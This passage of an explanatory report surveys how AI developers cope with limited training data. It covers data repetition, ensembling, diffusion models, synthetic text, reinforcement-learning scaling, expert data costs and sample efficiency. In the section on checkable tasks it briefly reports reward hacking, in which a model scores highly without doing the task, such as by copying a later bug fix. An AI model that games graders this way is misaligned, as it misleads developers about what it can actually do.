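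In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but limited data. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each made the best number of passes over the data. When they tuned weight decay, raising it to as much as 30 times the usual value, loss fell steadily as model size increased. They estimated that an infinitely large model trained this way would do as well as the usual recipe would with 2.3 times as much unique data. For the largest single model they trained, the equivalent figure was 2.1 times.

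They gained more from ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the usual recipe would with 3.75 times the data. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size raised this to 5.2 times. The usual recipe already repeated its data, so these gains come on top of those from repetition. Their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggested that the advantage stays about the same as datasets grow, though they covered a narrow range of dataset sizes.

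Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of them. Distillation avoids most of this by training one model to imitate the output of another model or an ensemble. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters each into one model of 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling.

The same methods also helped an existing model learn a specialist subject. The team continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on mathematical text. Combining eight copies, each trained for several passes over 4 billion tokens, gave an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests. One copy trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team reported a 17.5-fold saving in data. The saving came from repetition, ensembling and smaller batches (less text processed between adjustments to the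 model), while weight decay did not help here.

### Diffusion language models

Another proposal is to change what the model predicts. A masked diffusion model predicts tokens hidden at random in a passage, using the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next token. The hidden tokens change with each pass, so repeated passes over the same text train the model on somewhat different prediction tasks.

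Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They fitted Muennighoff's formula to the diffusion models and got an R* of about 500. For these models, up to 100 passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text.

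Diffusion models need a great deal of compute before this advantage appears. The team found that the compute at which they overtake ordinary models grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of unique data. For a dataset of 1 billion tokens, their formula gives about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which many companies could afford. For the 29.2 trillion distinct tokens in Microsoft AI's collection, it gives 3.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 70,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. Even if the formula is badly wrong at that scale, diffusion seems suited to small specialist datasets.

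Later work also found that stronger regularisation removes most of the diffusion models' advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues had used the usual weight decay for both kinds of model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48, which makes them about equal because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models with enough regularisation do as well or better.

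Xu and colleagues trained ordinary language models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters to predict the next token from both the clean text and a copy with random gaps. When added to strong weight decay, this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data, but it took roughly twice the compute per step.

Their runs also showed that a shortage of text hurts larger models more than the Chinchilla formula implies. The formula applies the same penalty for limited data at every model size, but the gap between models trained on 100 million and on 400 million unique tokens widened as the models grew.

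### What reuse would add at the largest scale

The table applies Muennighoff's formula to Microsoft AI's 29.2 trillion distinct tokens. It assumes the model grows with the number of tokens processed, at 20 tokens per parameter, so compute rises with the square of the number of passes.

| Passes | Effective data (trillion tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
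| 1 | 29 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| 4 | 109 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 8 |
| 8 | 192 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 33 |
| 16 | 306 | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | 131 |

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would reach the four-pass row in about 16 months and the sixteen-pass row in about three years. Assuming four passes is fairly safe, but the figures for eight and sixteen are probably too high because this formula leaves out the harm from overfitting that later teams measured. If the constants from Qin's team held for a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, the effective data would never exceed 34 trillion tokens, however many passes the model made, but nobody has published a controlled test near that size.

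Strong weight decay is the most promising addition, since it adds almost nothing to the cost of training. If it made data go 2.3 times as far at the frontier, it would delay a shortage by about 11 months, with demand growing at its historical rate of 2.4 times a year. The full 5.2-fold gain from ensembling would delay it by nearly two years.

The larger gain would take far too much compute for now. The five-model ensemble that Kim's team trained on 200 million tokens took roughly 10,000 times the compute of a single pass with a model of the standard size. The same recipe on 29.2 trillion tokens would need about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 14 times the largest run that Epoch AI has projected to be feasible by 2030. The forms of reuse that need the most compute therefore suit narrow subjects such as mathematics, where datasets are small enough to make them practical. With general text, developers would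 run out of compute before they got the full benefit of reuse.

### Putting a price on data

Most of these laws take the amount of unique data as given, although a developer can often buy more. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, treat it as something to buy alongside compute. Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and E is the unavoidable minimum, as before. T is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, and D here is the number of unique tokens. The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and a model that is too large for its unique data. The pair fitted the law to four sets of their own experiments and five published sets of language-model runs. The law predicted the held-out runs, which used the most compute or data, better than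 five rival formulas in 16 of 18 tests.

They then set a price for each unique token and each FLOP and looked for the cheapest way to reach a given loss. At the best allocation, the last dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it buys new text, a larger model or longer training. Data is the bottleneck, by the first section's test, whenever a dollar of new text would lower the loss more than a dollar of compute.

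Their worked example has a total budget worth about 10²² FLOP. The dollar prices below assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed.

| Price of a million unique tokens | Unique tokens bought | Passes | Parameters | Share of budget spent on data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 320 billion | 1 | 5.2 billion | 0% | 2.14 |
| $0.014 | 120 billion | 2.7 | 4.4 billion | 12% | 2.14 |
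| $1.40 | 6.3 billion | 80 | 1.2 billion | 63% | 2.30 |
| $14 | 0.86 billion | 1,250 | 0.21 billion | 86% | 2.66 |

At prices typical of web text, paying for data makes almost no difference to the loss, because a few extra passes make up for buying less. At a thousand times that price, data takes most of the budget and the model is much worse. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The pass counts in the last two rows are certainly too high for ordinary models, because their law has no penalty for training too long. They fitted it to the lowest loss reached at any point in a run.

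Paying people to write new text costs far more than anything in the table. At the typing speed in the previous section's example and a wage of $32 an hour, each token costs a cent, or $10,000 per million. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a cent also pays for training about 12,000 more times on a token the developer already has. Repetition soon stops helping, though, and it can't teach a skill that the text doesn't contain.

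## Making new training data with compute and paid experts

Developers have three main ways to make new training data. They can have models rewrite or generate text, let models practise on tasks whose answers software can check, or pay specialists to demonstrate their work and build practice tasks. Costs range from cents per million tokens to thousands of dollars per task, and the cheapest methods add the least coverage.

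### Rewriting and generating text

The simplest kind of synthetic data is paraphrased text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a typical procedure. A model rewrites each web document several times in the style of a Wikipedia article, and the developer then trains on a chosen mix of rewrites and originals. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the originals 1,243. Training on paraphrases presents the same facts in several wordings, whereas ordinary repetition reuses identical sentences. Qin and colleagues extended their law for repeated text to predict when a developer should switch from repeating to paraphrasing.

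Paraphrasing costs very little. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the document lengths above and the previous section's chip costs, a million tokens of rewritten text cost about 6 cents. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than in training, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, a trillion tokens would cost about $600,000, compared with $10 billion to pay people to type them.

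In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested how well synthetic text works as training data. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in two styles and writing new textbook chapters from randomly chosen keywords.

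| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, Wikipedia-style rewrites | No faster than web text | At one third of the mix, reaches the same loss 5–10 times faster in longer runs | About 30% |
| Question-and-answer rewrites | No faster than web text | Similar gain | About 50% in small runs, 30% in larger ones |
| New textbook chapters | Clearly worse than web text | Better than web text at one third of the mix after about 20 billion tokens, worse at two thirds | Under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |

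The speed-up is probably smaller for a frontier developer. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, so some of the benefit may come from rewriting badly written pages, and companies such as Microsoft AI already discard most of those. The study also measured loss rather than performance on practical tasks.

A 30% share of synthetic text adds only 43% to the total amount of text. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by about five months, unless the faster learning also holds at larger scale. Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that bigger models tolerate less synthetic text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found the opposite, with the best share rising from about 12.5% for a model of 3 billion parameters to 25% for one of 6 billion. It tested no share above 25% for the larger model, so the best share there could be higher.

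Using a larger model to generate the text didn't reliably help. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model made better training data than a 3-billion-parameter model's, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse. Synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web. Researchers worry that this narrowing could build up if each generation of models trains on the output of the last, which is called "model collapse". Kang and colleagues tested a single generation and saw no such damage from rewrites, but the textbook chapters did produce the pattern that collapse theories predict.

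Rewriting existing data adds quantity and can improve quality, but it does little to broaden the topics the data covers, because a rewrite can contain only what was in the source or what the generator learned in training.

### Practising on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can produce better text than the model's average output, because a grader separates good attempts from bad ones. In the common method, the model attempts one task several times, and the training software subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If successes score 1, failures score 0 and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The software then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, and the updated model attempts new tasks.

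A small set of tasks can yield a lot of text this way. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems. A model attempted 512 problems 16 times each in every round, so over 200 rounds it made 1.6 million attempts in about two passes over the problems.

Tasks that a model always solves are as useless for training as ones it never solves, because every attempt then gets the average score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and start-ups that build RL environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Developers therefore keep needing harder tasks as their models improve.

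The interviewees' biggest concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might copy the fix from a later version of the code. Graders can also be wrong by accident. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, and that 59.4% of the 138 tasks checked had substantial faults. Even sound tests check only whether code works, so a model can pass them with a badly designed program.

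Skills learned through RL carry over unevenly to other tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained one model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training made it better at programming but not at other tasks in general.

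Cheng and colleagues also found that RL mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. The Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. In mathematics, models often became more likely to succeed on one attempt but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts. But on a planning puzzle that the Qwen model had rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts.

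### How RL improves with more compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this. They found that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the highest success rate the curve approaches, M is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves and found that the curves' accuracy varied with the training mix and the subject.

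In some of Khatri and colleagues' shorter runs, B was about 2, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. Ten times M gives 99% of the gain, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing. Larger batches, longer attempts and a larger model all raised the ceiling. The larger model beat the smaller one's result with a sixth of the RL compute. The curves assume a fixed set of tasks, and the team left the effect of adding tasks to future work.

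The philosopher Toby Ord is much more pessimistic about RL. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Letting such a model process 100 times more tokens per question raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Using a rough conversion from inference to pre-training, Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times more pre-training compute.

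Part of Ord's explanation is that a score contains little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord calculates that each token gives a model at most 16 bits of information early in pre-training and a few bits later on. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt. If an attempt is 20,000 tokens long and pre-training yields three bits per token, pre-training on the same number of tokens would provide 60,000 bits, compared with at most one from the score.

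At first, developers could improve models by scaling up RL without adding much to total training compute, because RL used so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. Once RL and pre-training use equal compute, a tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord therefore expects developers to return partly to pre-training and spread compute across pre-training, RL and inference.

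Critics have raised several objections:

- If RL always gave the same small amount of information per unit of compute, it would need more compute to reach any given score, but each further doubling would help as much as before. Something else must make the returns shrink faster. Longer attempts could be part of the reason, since each score then covers more tokens.
- Developers increased RL compute much faster than their supply of tasks, so models may have overfitted to the tasks they had. More varied tasks could improve the returns.
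- RL can teach a model to operate software or finish long jobs that web text hardly describes. Its value there doesn't depend on how it compares with pre-training at mathematics.

Ord's millionfold figure is the weakest part of the argument, because it extends two rough relationships far beyond the data. The claim that RL gives diminishing returns is better supported, and Khatri and colleagues' curves also level off. Those curves are also consistent with the critics' point about tasks. When the model and the tasks are fixed, most of the gain from compute comes early, and the developer then needs a better method, a larger model or possibly new tasks to get much further.

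### The price of environments and expert work

Labelling training data used to be cheap. Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for labelling that helped make ChatGPT less toxic (Goldman, *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring*, 2024). By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers to train models (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Specialists write example answers, grade a model's work, draw up marking schemes, or design tasks for RL environments.

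| Item | Usual price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Record of one user's actions in an app | $150–$440 | Huxiu |
| Complete record of a piece of office work | About $1,500 | Huxiu |
| One RL task with its grader | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Working copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Working copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

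One copied website can support hundreds of tasks. A developer that wants sole use of an environment pays four to five times as much.

These prices seem lower when compared with the cost of the compute that each task uses. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. The compute then costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task is a false economy. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, and they used a retail price for tokens, which is higher than a developer's own costs. An essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated only $10 to $1,000 per task, though a reader replied that this was too low by a factor of ten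 or a hundred.

With Mechanize's compute figure and a price of $1,000 per task, 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million to buy and $240 million to train on. Making that many good tasks would also be difficult. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but their work is hard to check, partly because some contractors have a language model do the work. They also complained that many copied websites are too faulty to train on. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now measure whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

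### Data spending compared with compute spending

No public accounts show what the industry spends on data. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that put spending at more than $10 billion in a year, most of it by about five companies. Will Depue's *A Stargate for Data* (2026) puts payments to outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year. Both figures mark a large rise since 2024, when Scale AI, then one of the biggest suppliers, had revenue of just over $1.4 billion, according to SemiAnalysis.

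Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to figures from The Information relayed by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from developers of foundation models, and roughly two thirds went to contractors. In November, the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*.

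Compute still costs far more than training data. OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that the company forecast spending $500 million in one year to buy training data, or about 3% to 6% of those training budgets. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

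Data could be the bottleneck even if developers spend only a small share of their money on it, because that depends on what an extra dollar would achieve. Low spending could mean that developers already have enough data, or that they can't find enough good data to buy.

### The case for a data megaproject

Depue, an AI researcher, thinks developers are spending far too little on data. *A Stargate for Data*, named after OpenAI's data-centre programme, calls for a data-collection effort on a similar scale.

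Depue regards the internet as a one-time subsidy. Decades of public writing gave developers a huge dataset for free, but they are now running short of new text and hard problems with known answers. Depue believes pre-training and RL can teach models most economically valuable work, given modest improvements in methods and more compute. But models lack data showing how that work is done. Much of this information is in company files or people's heads, including undocumented procedures and unusual cases. Depue expects models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them.

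On this view, the speed of data collection sets the speed of automation. Better learning methods wouldn't remove this constraint, because even a very efficient learner can't learn an unwritten procedure without some record of it. Depue also argues that data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it lets a model do all of a job instead of 99% of it.

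As evidence, Depue cites OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, and attributes both largely to focused work on data, tasks and environments. Depue predicts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. They should first survey what data exists and what is missing, Depue argues, then work backwards from the likely weaknesses of a 2030 model to the data that would fix them. Developers could then license data, buy whole companies for their records, persuade firms to stop deleting files, or run businesses at a loss to learn how they work. Governments could make publicly funded researchers share their data.

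Spending could grow from $7 billion to $100 billion in four years, as forecast, but it would have to nearly double every year. At Mercor's recent growth rate of 70%, it would reach about $58 billion. Compute budgets could support the larger figure, since The Decoder reports that OpenAI alone expects to spend nearly $440 billion on training by the end of the decade. But the forecast that PC Gamer describes had OpenAI's spending on data falling.

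Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* supports the claim that training data covers jobs unevenly. Mercor matched 29 public benchmarks to official lists of the tasks in American jobs. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They reached 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. This evidence is indirect, because benchmarks show what researchers test, not what developers train on. Mercor also has a commercial interest in filling the gaps.

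The most serious practical obstacle is that companies may refuse to sell their data. One reader of Depue's essay pointed out that a firm's private records are often its competitive advantage, and selling them could help an AI developer offer the same service to the firm's rivals. The reader suggested that models could instead learn on the job inside each company, without passing anything back to the developer. Foody already encourages companies to train their own versions of open models. If many do, private data could help automate work without reaching the largest developers.

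### Evidence from mathematics and visual perception

Mathematics shows how far models can go when software can check the answers. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October 2026 and the next day put it into Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

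Nobody could have bought worked solutions to these problems, because none existed. Human examples therefore don't cap what a model can do. A proof checker can score any number of attempts with very little compute, and it is much harder to get a wrong solution past it than past a set of software tests. In subjects where proofs can be checked this way, developers can turn compute into new data of very high quality.

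The proofs don't establish Depue's claim that data collection was the main cause. Developers also used enormous amounts of inference, which fits Ord's view of where recent gains come from. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee progress elsewhere. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less than other kinds of task do.

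*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) shows that models also fail on questions that are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues built its 544 questions from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though that figure applies to questions chosen to be difficult for models, not to their everyday mistakes. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text, presumably because thinking for longer doesn't correct a misread picture.

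Poor coverage in the training data is a more likely cause of these errors than a simple shortage of data, since the world has vast amounts of images and video. A caption may mention that a photograph shows a bicycle, but it seldom describes which cable passes behind which. The fault could also lie in how models process images, in which case better data would help less. Developers could test this cheaply by generating pictures with software that records where every object is, so that each question comes with a correct answer. If training on these pictures fixed the errors and the improvement carried over to real photographs, poor coverage would be the likely cause.

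## Whether learning methods are the real limit

People learn to talk, read and do skilled work from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. Some researchers conclude that the main limit on AI is the way models learn, and that better methods would produce much more capable models from existing data and chips. They call the ability to learn from little data "sample efficiency".

### Human and machine learning compared

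*The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake 16 hours a day until the age of 18, that comes to

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

This is about 280 million tokens, though Patel uses a rounder figure of 200 million. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, nearly 120,000 times the 280 million figure. Forethought estimates that current models are trained on between 100,000 and a million times more tokens than a person processes in a lifetime.

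One of several flaws in the comparison is that evolution may give people useful knowledge at birth, whereas a model starts with random parameters. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. So evolution could have supplied a good learning method, but hardly a large store of facts.

People also bring years of experience to any new task. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, describes an experiment in which researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game. Completion times rose from under two minutes to over 20 minutes, which suggests that much of the players' apparent speed at learning came from what they already knew.

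Text is only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that counting sights and sounds would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would narrow the gap with DeepSeek-V4 to a factor of between about a hundred and a few thousand. But deaf and blind people receive far less of this input, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that their general reasoning is often normal even when their language skills suffer.

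Brain size may explain some of the rest. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, while Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. But as the first section showed, even an infinitely large model would still need about a seventh as much data.

A fairer test would give an educated adult and a fully trained model the same new skill to learn. Models do well if the skill fits into a single session. They can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once, but their parameters don't change, so they lose the knowledge when the session ends. They do much worse at learning skills that last. Patel notes that a programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up another language, while a model needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggled to learn from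 experience on EBR-bench, a test based on a complex board game.

### The case for a better learner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a second student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to explain human skill at them. Sutskever takes that skill as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

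One possible difference between people and models is that people can judge their own progress during a task. In the simplest form of RL, a model gets feedback only at the end of a task, which can take a long time. In an essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord notes that one set of software tests let OpenAI's o3 model use about 16 million tokens per task. A learner driver, by contrast, can tell within seconds that a turn is going badly. Sutskever expects developers to give models a similar running estimate of how well they are doing, called a value function, but he thinks it would mainly speed up learning and not solve the deeper problem of generalisation.

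Sutskever calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, says an age of research is now replacing it, and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He thinks the goal should be something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first and learns each job by doing it, but he declined to explain how to build one. His argument also suits his company, which had raised $3 billion and could not match its rivals' spending on compute.

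Developers are paying to teach models one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel also argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that most of this work would be pointless if a model that learns like a person were close.

By June 2026, Patel had also explained why the inefficiency might not matter much. A developer trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions. At the previous section's prices, 100,000 RL tasks cost about $340 million to buy and train on, or 34 cents per session over a billion sessions. Poor sample efficiency is therefore affordable for common tasks, but it is a much bigger problem for skills that are rare, change quickly or exist in only one workplace.

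### Forethought's argument

Forethought accepts that models learn inefficiently but argues that AI could fix this itself. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, is among those who expect a solution fairly quickly, according to Transformer. The Forethought essay describes three phases. First, developers keep scaling until AI systems match people at AI research. Those systems then improve AI software faster and faster, even though the supply of chips hardly grows, which the essay calls a "software intelligence explosion". Finally, the resulting models learn jobs across the wider economy.

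In this argument, software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can reuse one dataset in any number of experiments, so faster research does not require more text. The research would eventually produce a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's.

That method would also have to work outside the data centre. Forethought distinguishes between a trained model, which generalises poorly, and the method that trained it, which usually generalises well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to master both games. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Automated researchers could develop a method on mathematics and coding, then test whether it also works for learning accounting software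 or an old government computer system.

Forethought sees two ways in which data would slow the explosion. The first is that data gets harder to improve above the level of the best human experts. Developers can reach that level by filtering out bad text or paying experts for demonstrations, but to go further, AI systems must spend a lot of compute working out better demonstrations than any they have seen. Forethought thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

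The second is that little has been written about new techniques for models to learn from. Models understand the Transformer because they learned from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. If AI systems invented a replacement, they would have only their own few papers about it, and might be worse than humans at using it until they had generated enough examples.

Forethought argues that these problems would delay progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose one advance would take four months and the next would take one month. If poor data makes each take 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still faster. Forethought would be surprised if data made the whole process take more than twice as long.

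This depends on the delay being about the same at every step. In the example, progress would stop accelerating if the second advance took more than six months. That could happen if each new technique were further from anything in human writing and so harder to learn. One reader of the essay also objected that good researchers need a sense of which ideas are promising, and must keep updating it from very few examples as their field changes. AI systems might therefore need human-level sample efficiency before the explosion could start.

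Forethought also concedes that data could significantly delay the first phase, and its optimism is mainly about what happens after that. There is plenty of code to train on but little data showing how researchers choose good experiments. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research.

### Where past algorithmic progress came from

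Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate from past algorithmic progress, which researchers usually measure as the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The software explosion forecasts could be too high if much of that progress came from better data or larger training runs.

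Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements made the models 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7 times.

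They then compared Transformers with the LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. The trend implies an advantage of 352 times when extended to a typical 2023 training budget. The team also calculated that the benefit of switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's grows with scale. These two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain the team could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

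If this is right, researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have missed most of the past decade's gains. But the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend to about 100,000 times more compute. The team also ran no experiments on data.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, helps fill that gap. Patel and J. Han combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

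| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 1.3 × 10²², extrapolated | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla advice | 3.7 times | 1.3 × 10²², calculated | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times | 1.3 × 10²², from small tests | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Better training recipes, 2019–2025 | 3.7 times | 10¹⁹ | Dwarkesh Podcast |
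| Better datasets, 2019–2025 | 12.0 times | 10¹⁹ | Dwarkesh Podcast |

The last two gains overlap. Changing both the recipe and the data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times you would get by multiplying the separate gains.

Data probably matters less at the frontier than in this experiment. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit more from careful filtering. The comparison also doesn't capture the main value of many new methods, which is to make very large training runs possible. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of changes that cut the memory a model needs to handle long documents.

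Both studies weaken Forethought's starting point. Gains that appear only at larger scale would slow once compute stopped growing, and Forethought admits that this could plausibly block an explosion. Gains from better filtering can't continue indefinitely either, because the stock of web pages is finite. Automated researchers might still use that stock better, since they could test far more filters and mixtures than people do.

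### Whether research needs more compute

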